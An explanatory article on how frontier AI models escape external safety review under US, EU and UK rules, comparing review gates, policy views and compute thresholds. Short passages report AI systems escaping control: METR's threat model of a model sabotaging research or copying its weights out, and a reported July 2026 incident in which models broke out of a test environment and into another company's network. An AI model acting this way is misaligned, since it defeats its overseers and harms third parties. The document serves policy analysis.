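# How AI developers avoid external safety review

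## What external safety review is and where it applies

External safety review is the testing of an AI model, or the checking of its developer's safety claims, by people outside the company that built it. The models are large general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Before a release, the developer normally tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and reports the results in a document called a system card. Most large developers also publish a safety framework, a policy on which abilities require which safeguards. The developer does all of this work itself and has a financial interest in the launch.

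The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all let developers release a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, without an outside body's approval. Their existing measures are two US state laws (one not yet in force), a European regulation, a handful of voluntary testing agreements and a presidential order. Each covers only certain companies, models and times, so a model outside their scope can come into use without any outsider having examined it. "Avoid" here describes that outcome and implies nothing about motive. Legislators left some of the gaps deliberately, nobody seems to have foreseen others, and a few exist because developers asked for them.

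### Four forms of review

In government testing, public officials get access to a model and run their own experiments on it. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small centre in the Commerce Department, does this testing. The administration renamed it in autumn 2026, and its page at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified evaluations that focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models after their release, such as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google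 DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated the older two, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government founded in 2023. It also tests models by agreement, often before release, and has no legal power to require access.

No statute sets out CAISI's duties, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, so an administration can redirect it without asking Congress. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked about press reports that the White House had ousted two of the centre's leaders, that the centre had removed documentation of its agreements with companies, and that it could no longer publish its assessments of models. In November an Associated Press story, PBS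 News' *AP sources* (2026), reported that the centre's staff were answering informally to a White House office. The centre depends on the goodwill of companies for access and of the president for its mandate, though none of this shows that its tests are bad.

Independent groups do similar testing without government backing. METR, a nonprofit in California, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks a model can complete alone. Apollo Research, in London, looks for signs that a model deceives its users or developers. These groups work at a developer's invitation, and the developer decides what they may see and for how long.

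An audit examines the company and may not examine the model at all. The auditor checks whether staff followed the company's safety framework, for example whether they ran the tests it calls for or whether the monitoring it describes exists. The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed on 29 September 2026, relies on audits of this kind.

Disclosure to a regulator requires the least from the developer. The company writes a report and publishes it or sends it to an agency, but the report is reviewed only if someone inside or outside the agency checks its claims. Hands-on tests can reveal abilities the company missed, and audits can reveal steps it skipped. A disclosure contains only what the company looked for and found, and the main safeguard against a flattering account is the penalty for lying.

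### The five parts of a gate

A gate is a point, usually public release, that a model is supposed to pass only after review. Every gate has five parts: the companies it covers, the models it covers, the event that triggers the review, the time the reviewer gets, and the reviewer's power to stop the model.

Suppose a law applies to every company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. If such a company trains a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, it must give government testers access to the model for 30 days before public release, and the government may block the release. The law would cover Heron, an invented model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and whose maker has $800 million in yearly revenue. Heron can give an amateur instructions for most of the steps of growing a dangerous pathogen. The testers discover this in a 25-day laboratory trial, and the government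 blocks the release.

Heron could have escaped effective review without any change in its abilities. Nobody would have tested it if a start-up with $300 million in revenue had built it, or if the legislature had set the threshold at 10^27 operations. If the company had kept Heron for its own engineers, there would have been no release to trigger the review, although a thief or a careless employee could still have misused the model. If the review window had been ten days, the trial would have ended two weeks after the launch. If the government could only write a report, the company could have released Heron the day after reading the finding.

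Every version of the rule can be strict in four of its parts and still let a model avoid review because the fifth is weak. The headline number in a law, such as a compute threshold or a count of days, is therefore a poor guide to what the law covers.

### The state laws and the European regulation

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, 2025) and that would have required yearly outside audits. The new law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer and must publish a short transparency report at or before release. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue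 in the previous year, must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the transparency report, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the same office.

The law imposes few requirements for outside review. A large developer must describe how it "approaches" the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Read literally, this means a developer could comply by reporting that it involved none. The law constrains a company more if its framework promises outside testing, because breaking the framework is itself a violation. Even then, the company can change the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

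The legislature left the gap for smaller companies deliberately. In the opening findings of SB 53, it states the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledges that these companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that it may then have to legislate again.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself judged to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to MultiState. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendment, which she signed in March 2026, removed the ban and replaced the whole text with one close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* sets out the comparison.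 The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 it does not yet bind anyone.

A few of New York's terms are stricter than California's. The amended text from the New York State Senate gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, but not the model's capabilities.

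The EU AI Act reaches further. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can designate other models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties by demanding documents, evaluating a model itself or through independent experts, and requiring a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

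The EU AI Act leaves routine testing to the developer. The provisions for outside testing are in the EU Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary document that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to having independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. They also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model around the time of release, but they do not have to wait for an answer. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has to satisfy the Act in some other way.

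| Rule | Companies in scope | Models in scope | Trigger | Time for review | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in force since 1 January 2026) | Frontier developers; main duties above $500 million revenue | More than 10^26 training operations | Making the model available to third parties | None; the developer publishes at or before release | None; civil penalties afterwards |
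| RAISE Act, New York (takes effect 1 January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement for large developers | None | None on safety grounds; large developers may not operate without the statement |
| EU AI Act with Code of Practice (duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026) | Any developer that places a model on the EU market | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Crossing the threshold, then entering the market | No fixed period and no wait for approval | Yes: the Commission can require restriction, withdrawal or recall |
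| CAISI agreements, US (voluntary, since 2024) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Those the company submits | Usually a coming release | By arrangement | None |
| UK AISI agreements (voluntary, since 2023) | Developers that agree | Those the company submits | Usually a coming release | By arrangement | None |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026, US (voluntary) | Developers that take part | Models above a classified cyber threshold | Planned release to "trusted partners" | Up to 30 days | None |

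### The order of 2 June 2026

The arrangement in the last row of the table almost didn't happen. In May 2026 Trump postponed a draft order that would have let AI companies submit their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* lists the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Treasury among the testers and gives them 90 days. Other accounts differ on whether 90 days was a maximum or a minimum. Fortune (2026) described access "up to 90 days" before release, while SiliconANGLE (2026) described a request for models at least 90 days before release. Both describe participation as voluntary.

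According to PPC Land, President Trump postponed the order's signing on 21 May, the day of the planned ceremony, and Politico published the draft the next day. "I think it gets in the way of—we're leading China," Trump told reporters. Fortune reported a last-minute push against the order by David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported it. The developers were divided even though compliance would have been voluntary for all of them.

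Trump signed the AI executive order on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to the postponed draft, but the review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30. The change came after the postponement, which suggests a concession to the critics but does not prove one.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets up the review in its third section. Several agencies build a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyber operations. After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA sets the threshold and decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, and they jointly choose the "trusted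 partners" who will get the model early, for instance to harden critical infrastructure against attack.

The 30 days are counted back from the planned release to those trusted partners, although most summaries refer to the public release. "Up to" also sets no minimum, so a developer that offered access for a single afternoon would comply with the wording.

The choice of a cyber benchmark matters more than either. Heron, for example, is dangerous because of its knowledge of pathogens. If it is mediocre at hacking, it falls below the threshold and the order doesn't apply to it. CAISI could still test it for biological risk if its developer has signed one of CAISI's own agreements. In *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, the law firm WilmerHale interprets the order as adding a layer of classified evaluation on top of those agreements.

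Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so the lack of a power to block releases is deliberate. WilmerHale reads the order as imposing no safety testing, giving the government no veto, and leaving participating developers in control of their launch dates.

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, which contains the working rules. They met the deadline but did not publish the framework. The benchmark and the threshold are classified under the order, but the framework is not, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out. A White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the companies with the most models to submit, had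 commented on a draft, so they knew the rules and had a say in them, while other developers did not.

Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes mostly from unnamed sources who were briefed on White House meetings held on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Models whose weights anyone can download are exempt. During the 30 days, the model is kept in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single office is in charge. They reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that are as close to public release as possible. This makes the test more realistic, because reviewers see nearly the same product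 that users will get, but it leaves less time to fix any problems they find.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the secrecy was "baffling". The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argued that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release their products, without legal authority or oversight by Congress. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later that month the two sides reached an agreement in the lawsuit, but by early November the administration had declined to produce key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

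Protect Democracy overstates the formal requirements, since on paper no company needs approval. Its complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. Because the threshold is classified and the list of participants is unpublished, an outsider who sees a new model cannot tell whether the government tested it, whether it fell below the threshold, or whether its developer chose not to take part.

### Which rules can stop a release

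Of the rules in the table, only the EU AI Act lets a public authority take a model off the market because it is dangerous. The Commission can do so after an investigation, which will usually mean after launch. SB 53 cannot block a release. Once the RAISE Act takes effect, it can block one only if a large developer has failed to file its paperwork. CAISI, UK AISI and the reviewers under the June order can only report what they find and try to persuade.

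The US government has nevertheless used export controls, which are separate from all of these rules, to block a frontier model. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export of its newest models, Mythos and Fable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered access by foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for all users. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the department lifted the controls after the company added safeguards.

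The letter does not contradict the order, at least formally. Section 3(c) limits only what that section of the order authorises, and a later clause preserves the powers that agencies already have. Commerce used one of those powers, a provision of the export regulations that lets it inform a single company that a licence requirement applies. It is unsettled whether the provision extends this far. One question, raised in the Harvard Law Review, is whether a provider has "exported" anything when a person abroad sends a prompt to a model and receives a reply.

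The letter was a poor form of safety review. It came in secret and without warning, and Anthropic had no published threshold or test from which to know in advance that its models would qualify. The letter may still put some pressure on developers to take part in the voluntary framework, because a company deciding whether to hand over its next model for 30 days knows that the same government has shut down a competitor's product by letter.

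## Four views on what outside review should do

Whether a gap in these rules counts as a failure depends on what outside review is for. People who think governments should license dangerous technology will see the June order's lack of a veto as a serious flaw, while those who think governments should not license software will see it as the order's best feature.

The American debate includes four positions. Several senators and advocacy groups want mandatory review before release, with the power to block dangerous models. The White House wants testing by voluntary agreement. California's legislators chose to require companies to publish what they do, without requiring them to get permission. METR, which tests models, argues that release is the wrong time to begin review. Some people hold two of these positions at once.

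### Permission before release

In the United States, a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration to approve a new drug before selling it, and must obtain a federal licence before running a nuclear plant. Supporters of compulsory review for AI start from the same worry about conflicts of interest. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) quotes Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, asking whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Penalties imposed afterwards are a weak answer to this worry if the harm is catastrophic.

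The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says a federal law would need outside verification that companies keep their safety commitments. An agency would set minimum standards so that a company could not comply by promising very little. The agency could also change which models and developers the law covers, and federal experts would have legal authority to act quickly when a catastrophic risk appeared. ARI praised the original RAISE Act's ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, which New York has since removed from the act. Unlike drug regulation, ARI's proposal does not require the government to approve every model.

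The main attempt in the U.S. Congress to make testing compulsory is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AIREA). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced it on 29 September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme. Anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part. On request, they would have to hand over the system's code, training data, weights and details of how they trained it. A developer that did not comply could not deploy the system, including by publishing its weights. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

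AIREA has no revenue threshold, so it would cover Heron even if a start-up had built it. The department's testers would try to break the model's safeguards with the skill of a sophisticated attacker. They would look for signs that it could escape human control, deceive its operators, help a foreign adversary build weapons or threaten critical infrastructure. The list of harms also includes "significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and labour markets, which would be hard to assess in a laboratory test.

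Yet AIREA would not let the department block a model for being dangerous. The ban on deployment applies only to developers that don't take part or don't supply what the department asks for. Heron's maker could hand over the weights, receive a formal report on the pathogen instructions and release the model the next day. The bill also sets no minimum testing period.

A power to refuse might come later, because within 360 days of enactment the department would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, including certification procedures and licensing requirements. It would also have to develop options for the arrival of superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

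*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, presented the bill as a programme for "tracking" safety concerns and ensuring "real transparency", not as a licensing scheme. *Review* (2025), from the regulatory blog Chemical Facility Security News, noted that the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate developers, but called the duty to supply information, with its penalty, a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. It also noted that the bill provides no new money, a serious defect in a plan that depends on expert testers.

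Nobody has agreed on what a model must do to pass a review that could block its release, and this is a harder problem than money. A drug trial measures the effects of one product on one disease, but a general-purpose model has countless uses, and some of its abilities become apparent only after millions of people have tried it. In Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI called testing before deployment important but "not enough". He urged lawmakers to add a system for reporting harm after deployment, so that the government could learn as the technology changed.

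AIREA's staged design partly addresses this, because the department would test first and Congress would decide on licensing once it had some data. ARI would likewise base standards on practices that companies already follow, which would at least give regulators a starting point. Neither proposal specifies what an agency should do in the meantime with a model that alarms its testers but breaks no written standard. ARI's emergency power would cover that case, but its use would depend on the judgement of a few officials, which critics of compulsory review object to.

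### The Senate on 29 September 2026

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 (AIREA) has made little progress. PolicyRisk's tracker of federal bills lists it as "Introduced". The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican.

Pressure for a vote grew in September 2026, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about existential risks from their companies' products. According to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that recent break-ins by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had already signalled that his chamber would not act before the election.

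On 29 September, exactly a year after Hawley introduced AIREA, a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, reached the Senate floor (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Its sponsor, Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. That procedure skips the vote but fails if any senator objects, and Cruz objected.

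Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards and security controls, a power AIREA lacks. Developers would have had to put safety plans in place and give the board access to a new frontier model at least 45 days before release. They would have had 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. Warner told the Senate that the bill was "as pared down as possible", according to Roll Call.

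The bill was Warner's second attempt in three months. His first, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, would have required developers to send a model's weights to the National Security Agency at least 21 days before release or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. The text from Senator Warner's office (2026) defined a frontier model by its performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, so it would have covered Heron no matter how little computing power its maker had used. By September, Warner had more than doubled the proposed review period and chosen a civilian board to receive the model.

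Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and would have preferred a role for "independent judges". A judge, however, would need the same technical evidence as the board and would probably get it from the same experts. Cruz also objected that the bill did nothing about differing state laws, and framed AI as an economic and ideological race with China. Cruz's warning against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner" has some force on the question of haste, because the bill was so new that it did not yet have a number.

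Because one objection was enough, the episode is little evidence of how many senators support compulsory review. Hawley, a Republican, argued for mandatory testing before deployment in a newspaper article that same day. Cruz said he shared the concern about catastrophic risk and was working on his own bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that those talks had already stalled. Cruz told them that the two sides had no agreement yet and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. As committee chairman, Cruz also had a strong say over AIREA, so he was an obstacle to both the fast and the slow route to a compulsory test.

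### Review by agreement

While Cruz was objecting in the Senate, the heads of the largest technology companies were having lunch with Trump at the White House. In the commitments they signed that day, they agreed that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and allowed that it may make sense to turn some of the steps into law "over time". When reporters asked why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

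The administration has a better argument than Trump's answer. The June White House order attributes American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to a refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation". The version in the Federal Register (2026) makes it national policy to promote innovation and security by "working collaboratively with the private sector". The government needs that collaboration because the people who best understand a new model work for the company that built it, and CAISI is a small centre without a statute of its own. If the law required a test before every release, companies would have to wait for a handful of testers.

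A 90-day review could also use up much of a frontier model's commercial life, since the model may lead its rivals for only a few months. Trump cited the length of the review among his concerns when he pulled the May draft, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. VKTR, a news site about AI in business, attributed the narrower order to fears that aggressive regulation would slow American companies relative to Chinese ones. Trump put the point more crudely in September, when he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and said that China's president would do nothing to stand in the technology's way.

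Companies also have reasons to prefer agreements. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, broadly supported a House bill that would give CAISI a statutory basis. But its policy director, Patrick Hedger, told ArcaMax that the bill's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets at risk. An agreement can address this concern in advance. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) lists protections for confidentiality and intellectual property among the conditions of government access. The law firm also notes that rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities may get covered models, so the arrangement could strengthen defences against hacking as well as measure the danger.

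Supporters can add that "voluntary" understates the pressure on companies. Mondaq's legal commentary *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* suggests that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

Five Democratic senators, including Warner, see that pressure as the problem. On 3 August 2026 they wrote to the administration about the June shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) describes how Commerce cited an undisclosed security concern, which turned out to be a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic shut out all users because it could not check their nationality in real time. The company and the department then negotiated privately for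 eighteen days. During that time OpenAI also limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration.

The senators accepted that the security concerns may have been real. They objected that a government without a statutory process still intervenes, but does so without published standards, notice or a route of appeal. They also argued that competition with China is a reason for a statutory process rather than against one, because customers who cannot predict whether an American model will be available next month may choose a Chinese one. They noted that the shares of one Chinese laboratory roughly doubled after the shutdown. A single share price is weak evidence, but their reasoning doesn't depend on it. They concluded that a predictable process "requires a statutory framework".

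The administration could fairly reply that the shutdown came ten days after the order, before the agencies had designed the voluntary framework. The shutdown therefore showed what happens without an agreed process, which the framework was supposed to provide. This would be a good reply if customers and smaller developers could read the framework.

The industry is also divided on this question. On 9 September OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. He also backed global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". Mandatory requirements could range from filing a report to obtaining a licence, so the statement commits OpenAI to less than it may seem to. Still,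 it is some evidence against the claim that compulsory rules would ruin the companies.

### Disclosure without permission

A third group would leave the release decision with the company but require it to disclose its safety work. Their main text is the California Report on Frontier AI Policy of June 2025, which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Tino Cuéllar led the work. The report starts from the premise that outsiders know too little about how developers test and secure their models. It recommends that companies publish their safety practices and test results, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that governments collect reports of harm.

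Disclosure has several advantages as a first law. It can take effect without a team of government testers, it doesn't delay launches, and it doesn't require legislators to decide in advance what a safe model looks like. Once a company has published a safety framework, researchers can criticise it, employees can point out where the company departs from it, and under SB 53 the state can penalise the company for breaking it. Legislators can use the same information to write a better law later. The evidence was also changing quickly. According to the report, evidence of models contributing to weapons risks and loss of control grew between the March 2025 draft and the final version a few months later.

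The approach also has support in Washington. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports on a Senate proposal for the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, to enforce disclosure by certain AI companies.

ARI calls SB 53 "a good first step" but finds serious gaps in it. The state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement will depend on press reports, insider tips and the attorney general's suspicions. In ARI's reading, the law lets a large developer declare, in effect, that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". A company that discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use also has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. Newsom, who signed the law, said that it "does a little, not enough".

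The strongest support for ARI's position comes from the California Report itself, which warns that "transparency alone is insufficient". It cites the tobacco industry, which distorted public understanding of smoking despite the available evidence, and concludes that "independent verification mechanisms are necessary to validate industry claims". The report therefore supports disclosure combined with outside checks, but SB 53 enacted only the disclosure. Legislators from both parties in Illinois and Michigan have proposed bills requiring third-party audits, which would bring their states closer than California to the system the report supports.

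Defenders of SB 53 could reply that California can still add the missing part. Its legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, and a state agency must recommend updates to the law's key definitions annually. ARI accepts this and criticizes only the proposals to copy SB 53 into federal law. Congress can take years to amend a statute even when most members agree on the change, so a federal version might never go beyond disclosure.

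That distinction is fair, and it narrows the dispute. Few people argue that disclosure will always be enough. The disagreement is about whether the evidence already justifies doing more, and whether a weak law helps a stronger one pass later or takes its place.

### Danger before release

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticized company safety policies, and past testing by UK AISI, Apollo Research and METR itself, for concentrating on the period just before a public launch. Testing at that point makes sense for cars, toys and medicines, because the main danger is to the customer. But a powerful AI model that is still inside the company can harm people who have never used it.

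METR describes three ways this could happen. Criminals or a foreign state could steal the model's weights. Employees could misuse the model, for ideological reasons or for gain, with no outsider knowing it exists. Or the model could pursue goals nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights to computers outside the company's control. A test the week before launch would come too late for all of them.

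A company can withdraw a model from the public or stop its staff from using it, and the risk from that use ends. Training is much harder to undo, because once the weights exist, someone may steal them even if nobody runs the model again. A government that wants to limit the risk of theft has to ask about security before the training run begins.

The argument also reveals a difference between drug and nuclear regulation, which supporters of licensing often cite together. Drug regulators control what reaches patients, and a laboratory may hold an unapproved compound under fairly ordinary precautions. Nuclear regulators control who may possess the material at all. METR points out that developers of nuclear technology and researchers who study dangerous pathogens must take strong security measures long before anyone deploys their work, and it wants developers of the most powerful AI to do the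 same. Someone who finds the nuclear comparison persuasive should therefore be dissatisfied with review that happens only at release, however strict.

An incident in July 2026 supports the premise. According to Senator Gillibrand's office, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network without being told to. Rules that begin at release would not have applied. The incident is weaker support for testing earlier, though, because it happened during a test. Better containment would have helped more than earlier testing, and METR recommends both.

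Testing a model earlier has drawbacks. The model changes throughout its development, so a tester who examines it in March may learn little about the product people use in June. Some dangers also begin with public release. Heron can give pathogen instructions to a few hundred employees before launch and to anyone with a browser afterward. Outsiders who visit during development would also see more of a company's secrets and could become a route for theft.

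METR anticipates much of this. It says in footnotes that testing before deployment is probably necessary, that it can prevent many harms, including the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, and that laboratories should not stop doing it. METR also grants that openness can conflict with security, and that keeping a model's existence secret gives it some protection. At minimum, it asks companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It also asks them to forecast what the next model will be able to do, monitor how staff and AI agents use the current one, and publish the policies they use to decide whether to continue. Most of this is compatible with a test at release. But METR does not say who would make companies do any of it, so its argument still depends on one of the other three views for enforcement.

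### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk a company may impose on the public for the sake of faster progress. Much of the rest is about questions that evidence can help settle.

AIREA and SB 53 both apply above 10^26 training operations. If dangerous models can be built with less, AIREA's licence requirement and SB 53's duty to disclose would both miss them. Warner's July definition, which is based on what a model can do, would then look better, though it is harder to apply. AIREA also counts publishing a model's weights as deployment, while the White House framework reportedly exempts open-weight models. Defenders of these models argue that openness invites more scrutiny than any agency could provide, but that argument depends on whether the scrutiny takes place in time to prevent harm.

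METR's argument raises the question of whether internal use needs its own approval requirement or only better security and reporting. Cruz and ARI also disagree about state rules. Cruz wants a federal law to end the patchwork, whereas ARI fears that Congress would replace the state rules with something weaker and then not change it for years.

Review by agreement can work if companies give testers enough time even when a rival is about to launch, and if they choose reviewers who are willing to deliver bad news. Schatz and Trump gave opposite answers on the same day about whether companies would do this. Schatz pointed to the companies' incentives, and Trump pointed to the character of the people who run them.

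## Do compute thresholds catch the most capable models?

SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the Senate's AIREA bill all set their threshold at 10^26 training operations. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some at the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train. The threshold therefore already misses some of the most capable models, and it will probably miss more as training becomes more efficient.

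### Why legislators count operations

Training a large model takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, and a developer can estimate the total before starting. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six operations by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of data needs about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the American threshold. Legislators can set a threshold like this without defining what a dangerous model can do.

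Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, describes training compute as a useful proxy for a model's capabilities. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defended the use of compute in law, arguing that larger training runs have led to greater abilities, some of which could be misused, such as automated hacking. It also advised regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

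### What the laws count

According to the California Department of Technology, SB 53's threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations counts the original training run and any "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and the training process rewards good answers. Because this later work counts, a company can't stay under the threshold by stopping the first stage at 9 × 10^25 operations and doing the rest afterwards.

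Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a training run above the compute threshold, even if it never finishes the run. The $500 million revenue test, which includes affiliates' revenue, separates large frontier developers from the rest but doesn't affect which models are covered. A company with $10 billion in revenue whose models were all trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would therefore have no duties under the law. The amended RAISE Act also uses both tests.

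The EU AI Act's legal test is whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The compute threshold of 10^25 only creates a presumption, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is an exception. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. In doing so, the Commission weighs criteria listed in an annex to the Act, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. It can also change the threshold itself without a new law.

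### The Claude models below the line

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the year's Claude models had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, many with far fewer. His post was mainly a response to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published data on how well his company's models predict text, and it gave the equivalent data for Anthropic's models. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, discussed the consequences for regulation the same day. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), summarises those remarks.

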